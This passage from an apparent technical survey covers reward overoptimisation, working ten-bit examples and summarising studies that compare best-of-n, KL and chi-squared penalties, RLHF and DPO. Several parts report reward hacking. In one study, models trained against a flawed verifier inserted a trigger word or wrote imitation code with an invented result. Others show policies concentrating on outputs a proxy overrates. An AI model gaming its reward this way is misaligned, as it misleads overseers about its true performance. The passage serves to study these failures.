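The least accurate supervisor is harmless. The blind and biased supervisors differ by only one percentage point in accuracy, yet after optimisation the biased one overrates the policy's outputs by 0.88 points on average. Only 16 of the 1,024 strings have the defect, so few random pairs include one, and mistakes about them hardly affect accuracy or correlation. But one of them has the highest score, and strong optimisation concentrates the policy on it. At β = 0.05, 70% of the optimised policy's outputs have the defect.

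The blind supervisor's error stays small because the defect is unrelated to the merits, so optimising for merits leaves the last six bits random. Suppose instead that the base policy produced the defect in a quarter of the strings with all four merits and in no others. The defect would still appear in one string out of 64 before optimisation. After the same optimisation, it would appear in about 24% of outputs, because nearly all of them would have four merits. To judge how dangerous a blind spot is, the experimenter therefore has to know which visible features accompany the hidden one.

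Accuracy also depends on the policy that generates the pairs. Under the earlier uneven base policy, where each bit is a one with probability 0.3, even a supervisor that misjudged every pair involving the defect would be about 99.8% accurate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found a similar gap between error rates and outcomes when they trained language models on decimal arithmetic, where they knew the right answers, and added errors to the verifier. Random errors at moderate rates mainly slowed training. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model added it to mostly sound calculations and stopped improving early. When it was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and its true performance fell almost to zero. They showed that such a collapse can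 happen even when the verifier accepts very few wrong answers at the start of training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on verifier errors, concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error, but warns that the strong evidence for this comes from a narrow set of settings.

A sensible way to set the strength of a flaw is to increase one number from zero, such as the bonus for the defect, and report all three measures at each value. The experimenter can then run a control supervisor that has the same accuracy but whose errors are random. For the supervisor that counts the defect as a merit, the control would be an otherwise perfect supervisor with 3.1% of its labels flipped at random. If a method works with the control but fails with the biased supervisor, the pattern of errors caused the failure rather than their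 number.

For a small output space, the experimenter can compute the error after optimisation before training anything, by tilting the base policy towards the supervisor's score at several values of β. In a larger space, the experimenter can sample outputs to check using best-of-n with that score. If the method trains a reward model, the experimenter should repeat the measurement on the reward model's scores, because the reward model has its own errors. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) explains that these scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the comparisons used to train the reward model. A reward model can therefore misjudge the optimised outputs even when the supervisor would have judged them correctly.

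## Measuring what happens when a flawed proxy is optimised

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while true quality falls. To measure it, the experimenter fixes the quality function, the proxy and the base policy, and varies only the strength of optimisation. This means lowering β in steps for the tilted optimum, raising n for best-of-n, and saving the policy at regular intervals for a training run. For each resulting policy, the experimenter computes the KL divergence from the base policy, the average proxy score and the average true quality, then plots both averages against the divergence.

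If the curve for the exact tilted optimum starts to fall, the proxy is the cause, and a better optimiser would only reach the decline sooner.

### A sweep on the ten-bit strings

True quality is still q = m/4 − h, where m counts the ones among the first four bits and h marks the defect. The proxy is now

r = m/4 + h/2.

The proxy values the merits correctly but adds half a point for the defect instead of subtracting a full point. The earlier supervisor that counted the defect as a merit had the same kind of bias, but its bonus was half as large.

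The two parts of the string don't interact, so under the tilted optimum each of the first four bits is 1 with probability e^(1/4β)/(1 + e^(1/4β)), and the defect appears with probability e^(1/2β)/(63 + e^(1/2β)).

| β | KL from base (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Outputs with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 0.508 | 0.484 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.575 | 0.537 | 2.6% |
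| 0.5 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.581 | 4.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.559 | 0.784 | 0.626 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 1.275 | 0.222 | 70.2% |
| 0.05 | 6.74 | 1.492 | −0.004 | 99.7% |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. True quality peaks at 0.626, where β ≈ 0.245 and the divergence is 0.585 nats. It drops below the base policy's level once the divergence passes 2.07 nats. In the limit, the policy produces only the string of ten ones, which has a true quality of 0.

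As 1/β increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy under the current policy, so it peaks where that covariance reaches zero. In this example, the covariance is the variance of m/4 minus half the variance of h. Under the base policy, these two terms are 0.0625 and 0.0077. The second is small because the defect is too rare to vary much. As optimisation gets stronger, the merits become nearly certain, so their variance shrinks, while the defect becomes more common, so its variance grows. Both terms equal 0.0486 at the peak. Beyond it, the defect term is larger, so further optimisation lowers average quality.

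Tilting multiplies the odds of the defect by e^(1/(2β)), which rises sharply as β falls, from about 7 at β = 0.25 to 148 at β = 0.1 and 22,026 at β = 0.05. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats RLHF as exponential tilting and concludes that it can amplify errors in a misaligned reward.

The beginning of the curve follows a general rule. Under weak optimisation, the gain in quality is the covariance divided by β, and the KL divergence is the proxy's variance divided by 2β². Eliminating β gives

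gain ≈ ρσ√(2 KL),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and ρ its correlation with the proxy, both under the base policy. In the example, ρ is 0.76 and σ is 0.279, which predicts a gain of 0.055 at β = 1. The actual gain is 0.052. Curves of this kind therefore start out nearly straight when plotted against √KL, and researchers often use that scale.

The peak cannot be predicted from the initial slope. Another proxy with random errors unrelated to quality, and the same correlation of 0.76, would produce a curve with the same initial slope. But that proxy's covariance with quality would never become negative, so quality would never fall.

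### Curves from a learned gold standard

The standard reference for such curves is the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. They trained proxies of between three million and three billion parameters to imitate their gold reward model. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, and measured the gold score during optimisation.

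Write d for √KL, and shift the gold score so that the base policy scores zero. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d).

The numbers a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises, and b sets how soon it starts to fall.

Both formulas imply a fixed ratio between the KL divergence at which the score peaks and the divergence at which all the gains are lost. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The exact ten-bit curve, which neither formula was designed for, returns to its starting level at 3.5 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues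 acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). No satisfactory formula was found for the proxy's own score.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves turned down later. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made little difference to overoptimisation. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

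At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so it had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and they conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score instead.

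To explain the decline, they separate two kinds of error. If the proxy is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality is normal too, the expected true gain is the proxy gain times

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the proxy's noise has the same variance as true quality, half of the apparent gain is real. The real gain therefore keeps growing as the apparent gain grows, so this noise can't make quality fall. The paper attributes most of the fall to proxies that go wrong on outputs unlike their training data. One example it gives is a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher and continues to do so after the extra length has stopped helping.

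Some of this is uncertain because the gold standard is itself a learned model. The gold model and the proxies are networks of the same family, and Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their setting might not transfer. If the gold model and a proxy share a mistake, exploiting that mistake raises both scores and makes the proxy look more robust than it is. The paper's curves also don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want, so testing whether gold-model results match human judgement requires evidence from people.

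### How much data a given divergence needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a rule in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence.

They derive it from a simple model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. Any policy's gain over the base policy is then at most

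σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same square root as in the ten-bit calculation, with a perfect proxy (ρ = 1). The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and nothing is known about the rest, so the best a policy can do is pick the best relevant response among those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M normal variables grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2M. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

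The formula suggests increasing K in step with ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the useful limit on K is about 13 nats. When M is the constraint, doubling the gain requires raising M to about its fourth power, so the amount of data needed grows very quickly.

Their experiments repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get 300,000 comparisons. For both best-of-n and tilting, the square-root-of-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M.

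The fit is impressive for such a crude model. In the theory, comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model generalises beyond it. The bound also describes the best possible use of the labels, so it predicts a ceiling rather than a decline. It assumes, too, that the labels reflect true quality, though noisily. If a supervisor rewards the defect in the ten-bit example, no number of comparisons will move the peak. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall with DPO.

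### Errors too large for a KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from a flawed proxy by keeping the policy close to outputs on which the proxy is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper models the proxy as true quality plus an error, and whether the penalty works depends on how often the base policy's outputs have very large errors.

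An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. If it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, the distribution is light-tailed. The proof takes a small amount of probability, c/t, and moves it onto outputs whose errors exceed a threshold t. This raises the average error by about c or more, at a KL cost of roughly

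(c/t) × ln(1/P(error > t)).

The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and two distributions of positive errors. In each row, the average error rises by at least ten points.

| Threshold t | Probability moved above t | KL, light tail e^(−t) | KL, heavy tail e^(−√t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 10.0 | 0.0099 |

With the light tail, rarer errors are larger but take proportionally more KL divergence to reach, so the total stays near 10 nats. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed falls to zero as the errors get rarer and larger. A policy can then behave like the base model 99,999 times out of 100,000, produce an output that the proxy vastly overrates the remaining time, and have an enormous average proxy score while its true quality stays at about the base model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic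 Goodhart.

Choosing a larger β doesn't help, because the normalising sum Z is infinite for every β when the proxy is heavy-tailed. There is then no tilted optimum, and the penalised objective has no maximum. The theorem doesn't show which policy training will produce. Other policies can also earn very high proxy scores, and Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

They also prove an encouraging result. If error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without bound as β approaches zero. Independence is essential here. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and only outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. That error averages zero at every quality level. Yet selecting for ever higher proxy scores doesn't raise average quality without bound, because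 the highest scores come from outputs in that range with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the tails of the normal distribution favour outputs near the top of the range, so it should be 1.)

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Scores on sampled text mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores on one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. They couldn't search every sequence, so higher-scoring ones may exist. But if errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the decline in the 2022 curves, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the likelier cause. The ten-bit proxy has this dependence,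 since its only error is on defective strings.

Heavy tails can be handled with a different penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case and puts more weight on large probability ratios. At order 2, it is the log of the average ratio of new to base probability, with the average taken over the new policy's outputs. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, this divergence is 5.4 nats in the top row, 86 in the middle and 977 at the bottom, so the penalty on the trick grows as the errors get rarer. The paper proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected proxy reward finite for tails of this type. In its experiments, higher orders also gave better agreement between proxy and gold reward than KL did.

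On a finite space, every error is bounded, so the theorem doesn't literally apply. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy can raise the average proxy score by at most the range of scores times √(KL/2). The ten-bit proxy ranges from 0 to 1.5, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gain of at most 0.11.

A large enough error can still produce the same effect. Suppose the proxy gave the string of ten ones a score of 1,000. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would be only 0.014 nats from the base policy, but its average proxy score would be about 9 points higher. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a bounded distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if its values are large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

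Random errors show this effect only in a large space. If an experimenter draws one error per string from the heavy-tailed distribution in the table, the largest is typically about 48 with 1,024 strings and 123 with 65,536. For the light-tailed distribution, the figures are 7 and 11. A test of heavy tails should therefore repeat the sweep on spaces of increasing size and check whether the proxy gain at a fixed, small divergence keeps growing. If the errors are unrelated to quality and large enough to outweigh it, strong optimisation ends at a string of roughly average quality, so the curve returns to the base level instead of falling below it.

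### Best-of-n with a flawed proxy

These are exact results for best-of-n with the ten-bit proxy, with ties broken at random.

| n | KL from base (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Outputs with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.766 | 0.692 | 4.9% |
| 12 | 1.40 | 0.913 | 0.748 | 11.0% |
| 64 | 2.77 | 1.080 | 0.582 | 33.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.69 | 1.404 | −0.086 | 99.3% |

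Best-of-n quality peaks at 0.748 at n = 12 and falls below the base level from n = 93. The peak is higher than the tilted optimum's 0.626. At 1.40 nats, the tilted optimum has a higher proxy score than best-of-12 (0.95) but a true quality of only 0.57, because it raises the flawed proxy more for a given divergence.

Best-of-n does better here because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Raising the proxy score of the string of ten ones from 1.5 to 1,000 wouldn't change its output, whereas the tilted optimum would put almost all its probability on that string. The two methods also differ in quality at equal proxy scores (the tilted optimum's quality is 0.59 at a proxy score of 0.913), so the similarity that Gao and colleagues saw between their two methods isn't a general rule.

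Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this decline for any base policy and any proxy. In their analysis, ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the base policy's outputs. C measures how well the base policy covers the outputs of a good target policy. It is the target's probability of producing an output divided by the base policy's, averaged over the target's outputs. A large C means the base policy rarely produces good outputs.

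Up to constants and a logarithm, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

C/n + √(nε²),

with scores on a fixed scale. The term C/n shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it likelier that a good output is among the candidates. The other term grows, because more draws also turn up more of the rare outputs that the proxy badly overrates. They construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow as √(nε²), so the decline at large n isn't an artefact of the proof. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), and in some cases best-of-n can't improve on its dependence on ε. If the largest probability ratio is also small, and not just the average one, best-of-n achieves the better rate of √(Cε²).

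No method can beat that better rate in general, because for any method there is a quality function and a proxy with the given error for which the shortfall is at least ¼√(Cε²). In the ten-bit example, the proxy is wrong by 1.5 on one string in 64, so ε² is 0.035. If the target policy chooses evenly among the 63 perfect strings, C is 1,024/63, or 16.3. The lower bound is then 0.19, and best-of-12's shortfall is 0.25. The bound applies to the worst proxy with that error, and the proxy in the example may be easier.

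Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, half the average squared difference between the probability ratio and one. The optimal policy gives each output its base probability times

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight increases in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially, so an overrated output gains much less.

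This makes a large difference on the ten-bit strings. The χ² policy has a true quality of 0.739 at β = 0.10 and stays above 0.72 as β falls to 0.02. With a KL penalty, true quality never exceeds 0.626 at any β. The χ² policy still collapses onto the string of ten ones when β is small enough, so whoever trains it has to choose a sensible β without seeing true quality.

Huang and colleagues apply the idea to a language model by drawing n outputs to estimate λ and then using rejection sampling. Increasing n only brings the result closer to the χ² policy for the chosen β, so their guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. The number of draws required is roughly proportional to 1/β, whereas rejection sampling from a KL-tilted policy can require a number exponential in 1/β.

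They tested the method on school mathematics problems using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini. With a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-8,192 was 5.6% less accurate than the base model, while their method was 0.9% more accurate. With a stronger reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and their method gained 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant, and they compared their method at its best β with best-of-n at a fixed n. They suspect that right-or-wrong scoring hides their method's advantage, because under such scoring the average and largest probability ratios are the same for a target that chooses evenly among correct answers.

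### Stopping early in small decision processes

The tests described so far involve a single choice among outputs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same decline in small Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects rewards. The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, random processes with up to 512 states, and trees.

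In one study, researchers drew two random reward functions for each environment and used one as the truth. They mixed the two in varying proportions to make ten proxies at different distances from the truth. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength, computing the policies by value iteration. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for rewards designed by people, but the decline can occur without neural networks or language.

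The explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these lists. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, because frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with how the environment works.

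An optimiser that takes the steepest route starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees, true reward rises as well. When the optimiser reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and continue along the face, and true reward may fall in the new direction. The same can happen at each further face. A smaller angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall less likely.

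Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the experimenter knows that the angle is at most θ, the optimiser stops as soon as the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible slope. Beyond that point, some true reward consistent with θ would start to fall. The rule prevented the decline in all their experiments, but also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments.

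The ten-bit example is a decision process with one step, so the rule can be checked exactly. The faces are the policies that give some string zero probability. With a uniform base policy, the steepest route passes through exactly the policies that the χ² penalty produces as β falls. True quality along this route peaks at 0.739, at the corner where strings with a proxy score of 0.5 reach zero probability.

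The proxy and the truth have a correlation of 0.76, which is the cosine of the angle between them, so the angle is 40 degrees. With this angle, the rule stops one corner earlier, when strings with a score of 0.25 reach zero. Quality there is 0.658, so the rule gets about two thirds of the available improvement. An experimenter can compute the angle because both functions are known. In practice, someone would have to estimate it from a limited number of reliable judgements, and if the estimate is too small, the rule may stop too late.

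## Comparing preference-training methods

In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether training a language model on human comparisons required reinforcement learning. Some results suggested that it did, while others suggested that DPO, or even plain supervised training, was enough. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain the conflict. There may be no single best method. With a known quality function, experimenters can change one condition at a time and find out when each method performs best.

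### The DPO loss and a fair comparison

DPO uses the policy's own gains in probability in place of a reward model's scores. Policy π implicitly gives output y the score

s(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

At the tilted optimum, this score equals true quality minus β ln Z, a constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another. For a comparison in which a rater preferred output w to output l, the loss is

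−ln σ(s(w) − s(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

DPO minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with k = 1, the average is lowest when the implicit gap equals the true quality gap for every pair. The policy that achieves this is the tilted optimum. For example, if two ten-bit strings differ only by one merit, the tilted optimum at β = 0.25 makes the better string e times as likely as the other.

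With perfect labels, DPO's implicit reward gaps keep growing until training stops, as do the gaps between a reward model's scores. The policy therefore keeps moving away from the base policy whatever the value of β. A fair test needs either noisy labels or a fixed stopping rule for both methods.

In a controlled comparison, RLHF and DPO use the same pairs, labels, base policy and β. Each method's exact shortfall is β times the KL divergence of its policy from the tilted optimum. Both methods reach the optimum if labels are unlimited, the comparisons cover every output, the models can represent the correct solution and training finds it. Any difference between the methods must arise because one of these conditions fails, and an experimenter can make each condition fail separately.

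### Models that can't represent the answer

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the reward model or the policy is too simple. Their main example has three outputs. A and B have a quality of 1, C has a quality of 0, and the base policy chooses each a third of the time. Each output is represented by a list of features, and C's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and B. The simple reward model therefore has to score C halfway between A and B. The simple policy has to place C's log-probability halfway between theirs, so the policy can't make A and B both likely and C unlikely.

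When only the policy is restricted, DPO comparisons between A and C push the policy towards A, while comparisons between B and C push it equally hard towards B. These pushes cancel, so the policy stays uniform however many labels it gets. RLHF first learns the correct scores, then searches for the best policy that the restriction allows, which is one that produces either A nearly always or B nearly always.

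The table gives exact values of the objective (average quality minus β times KL) for β = 0.1 and unlimited labels.

| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Restricted | Restricted | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The winning method differs between rows, even though the outputs, labels and base policy are the same. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, with exact training, RLHF is at least as good as DPO when only the policy is too simple, and DPO is at least as good as RLHF when only the reward model is too simple.

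If both models are too simple in different ways, either RLHF or DPO can do better, sometimes by luck. In one case, the only available reward model scores A at 0.1, C at 0 and B at −0.1. It wrongly ranks C above B, but its higher score for A moves the policy away from the uniform distribution, and RLHF reaches 0.729 while DPO stays at 0.667. Another case shows that a richer reward model can make RLHF worse than DPO. The proof is correct, but the difference is about 0.000005, so this case gives no practical reason to avoid richer reward models.

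Online DPO, which collects new labelled pairs from the current policy as it trains, doesn't always improve on ordinary DPO. In a numerical check with qualities of 12, 12 and 0, where only the policy was restricted, it reached the same poor solution as ordinary DPO. When the qualities were 24, 12 and 0 and both models had the same restriction, it found a better solution than either RLHF or ordinary DPO.

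To test these predictions on a network, Shi and colleagues used GPT-2-large with a learned harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. These results support the direction of the theory's predictions, but nobody can verify that a half-frozen network excludes the optimum, whereas this can be checked when there are only three outputs.

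### How many labels each method needs

With limited labels, the number of features matters too. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived bounds for reward models that are weighted sums of R features and policies whose log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, weighted sums of P features. They measured the shortfall in quality alone, so both methods pay a cost proportional to β for the KL penalty. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the remaining terms are

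RLHF: √(R/n)

DPO: P/(βn).

A smaller β reduces the loss caused by the penalty but increases DPO's error from limited data. Setting β near √(P/n) balances the two and makes DPO's term √(P/n), so the comparison depends on whether the reward model or the policy has fewer features. With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features and a million comparisons, the terms are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO. DPO would need 100 million comparisons to reach 0.01.

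The advantage can reverse when no weighted sum of the features matches the true reward. RLHF then has an extra error that more data can't remove. DPO's corresponding error shrinks as β falls, although a smaller β again requires more comparisons. These formulas describe how errors scale and aren't enough to predict which method will do better in a particular experiment. In a small output space, one can train both methods at several values of n and check whether their exact shortfalls follow the predicted rates.

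Shi and colleagues then found a case in which RLHF needs fewer labels even though both models have the same number of features, d. The output has two tokens, and each contributes to the reward. The first token's contribution is sparse because it depends on only k of that token's d features, where k is much smaller than d. The second token's contribution depends on a single feature, whose value also depends on the first token in a complicated way that can involve all of the first token's d features.

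The reward model scores the finished output, so it can use that single feature directly and has only a few first-token weights to learn. The policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, and the best choice depends on how much reward each first token will make available later. Learning this can require weights on all d features. When both methods are given the correct second-token weight, the squared error in the learned quality gaps is at most of order √(k ln d/n) for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. RLHF uses an estimator that favours weights of zero, but doing the same in DPO wouldn't remove the gap, because DPO's bound holds for any estimator.

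These rates show an advantage for RLHF only when n is below roughly d²/(k ln d), which is about 29,000 comparisons for d = 1,000 and k = 5, ignoring constants. At 10,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.06 for RLHF and 0.10 for DPO. At 100,000, they are 0.019 and 0.010 and no longer separate the methods. The result therefore applies when labels are scarce and doesn't show that DPO is always less efficient.

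In a test with GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separately trained reward model outperformed DPO's implicit scores as the data shrank. That fits the theory, but the true reward was another network, so the test can't show that sparsity caused the difference.

### Outputs missing from the comparisons

More labels don't help with outputs that never appear in a comparison. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this coverage problem with a counterexample that has three possible outputs. The base policy produces only two of them, and the comparisons include only those two, so DPO's loss depends only on them. A policy can fit their scores almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third output, which makes its KL divergence from the base policy infinite and its objective minus infinity. RLHF measures the KL penalty on outputs from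 the current policy, so the penalty includes any probability given to the third output. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy stays within 2R/β nats of the base policy.

Song and colleagues express the difference as two bounds of the form C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the learned scores on the base policy's outputs. C is the largest factor by which a policy can raise an output's probability over the base policy's. It is taken over all possible policies for DPO, but only over those within 2R/β nats of the base policy for RLHF.

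This separation can't appear with a uniform base policy on ten-bit strings at β = 0.25. With scores between −1 and 1, RLHF's limit is 8 nats from the base, but no policy can be more than 6.93 nats away, so C is 1,024 for both methods. A test of coverage needs a base policy that rarely or never produces some of the strings.

The counterexample shows an outcome that DPO's loss permits, but training may not reach it. Suppose the policy is a table with one adjustable number, or logit, per string, and each string's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Each DPO step raises the preferred string's logit, lowers the rejected string's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. If the base policy is uniform, the probability of a string missing from the data can never rise. In a neural network, however, outputs share parameters, so a step can raise the probability of outputs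 that no rater has seen. The growing share of infeasible sequences that Chen and colleagues found under DPO may be an example.

Shared parameters can also help. In a second example, Song and colleagues again use three outputs, with the second one's features halfway between those of the first and third. The data contain only the first two, and raters prefer the second. A policy that started with equal probabilities might end with 9%, 24% and 67%. Even the preferred output becomes less likely, because training extends the trend from the first output to the second on to the third. If quality really increases along that line, DPO has raised the probability of the best output without any data on it, but otherwise it has promoted a bad one. A tabular policy can't show either outcome, so conclusions about unseen outputs have to come from models with shared parameters.

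The proposed remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and measures it on new samples from the current policy, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats compared with DPO and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5%. This suggests that DPO's drift matters in practice, although a GPT-4 win rate can't measure how much improvement is still possible.

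### Sampling from the current policy

Tajwar and colleagues tested whether new samples also help when a reward model scores them. The reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so these samples add no new information about human preferences. The team varied how many samples it drew at a time while keeping the size of each training step the same. When more samples are drawn at a time, the policy trains for longer on samples from an outdated version of itself.

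The first experiments used a simple task in which response quality was known exactly. A response consists of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its quality is the average of the token scores. There are 10^20 possible responses, far too many to list. One quality function gave the highest scores to tokens that the base policy rarely produced, while the other gave them to roughly the tokens it already produced often. Training repeatedly updated the policy to imitate the best of several samples.

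The next level used language models and a quality function based on response length. In one version, shorter responses were better, so the base policy rarely produced the best ones. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the base policy already tended to produce. A third version again rewarded short responses but cut 95% of the responses in the training data to much shorter random lengths, so the data no longer resembled the base policy's output. At this level, the policy trained against a learned reward model, and the researchers could track the true reward by measuring length.

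The last level used ordinary instructions. The sampling tests used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference training. A gold reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so even this level didn't measure human judgement directly.

At each level, Tajwar and colleagues also compared methods that only imitate good responses with methods, such as DPO, that explicitly lower the probability of rejected ones.

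| Test | Best responses under the base policy | Fresher samples | Lowering rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens, first quality function | Rare | Clear benefit | Clear benefit |
| Ten tokens, second quality function | Common | Smaller benefit | Smaller benefit |
| Shortest response | Rare | Benefit | Benefit |
| Average length | Common | Little effect | Little effect |
| Shortest response, altered data | Rare | Benefit | Benefit |
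| Full-scale preference data | Probably rare | Benefit | Benefit |

Results at each level agreed with the main finding that fresh samples help most when the best responses are unlikely under the base policy. At full scale, the best responses were probably unlikely, because raters tend to prefer longer responses than the base policy writes. No full-scale test covered the opposite case, in which fresh samples should matter little.

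The size of the output space also affected how the methods ranked. With ten-token responses, IPO, a relative of DPO, beat imitation of the best samples under both quality functions, but with single-token responses, imitation beat IPO when the best tokens were already common. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that imitation works well enough when there are so few possible responses. Researchers who compare methods on a small output space should therefore repeat the comparison on a larger one before trusting the ranking.

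An online version of DPO sampled responses from the current policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the resulting pairs. It beat PPO, ordinary DPO and imitation in both tests that rewarded short responses, but all methods did about equally well when the target was average length.

The effect of reusing samples depended on the method. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one. For imitation, two updates were better than one, but many more made the results worse. Reuse probably hurt PPO less because PPO discounts samples that have become too unlike the current policy.

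The simple task also reproduced a puzzling effect of DPO-style training. With few prompts, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, but with more prompts, both became less likely while other responses became more likely. At full scale, training lowered the probability of both kinds of response in the small Pythia model but raised that of the preferred ones in a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on another dataset. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to model capacity and to how distinct the paired responses were. The two runs differed in both respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

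### Accurate rewards that train a policy slowly

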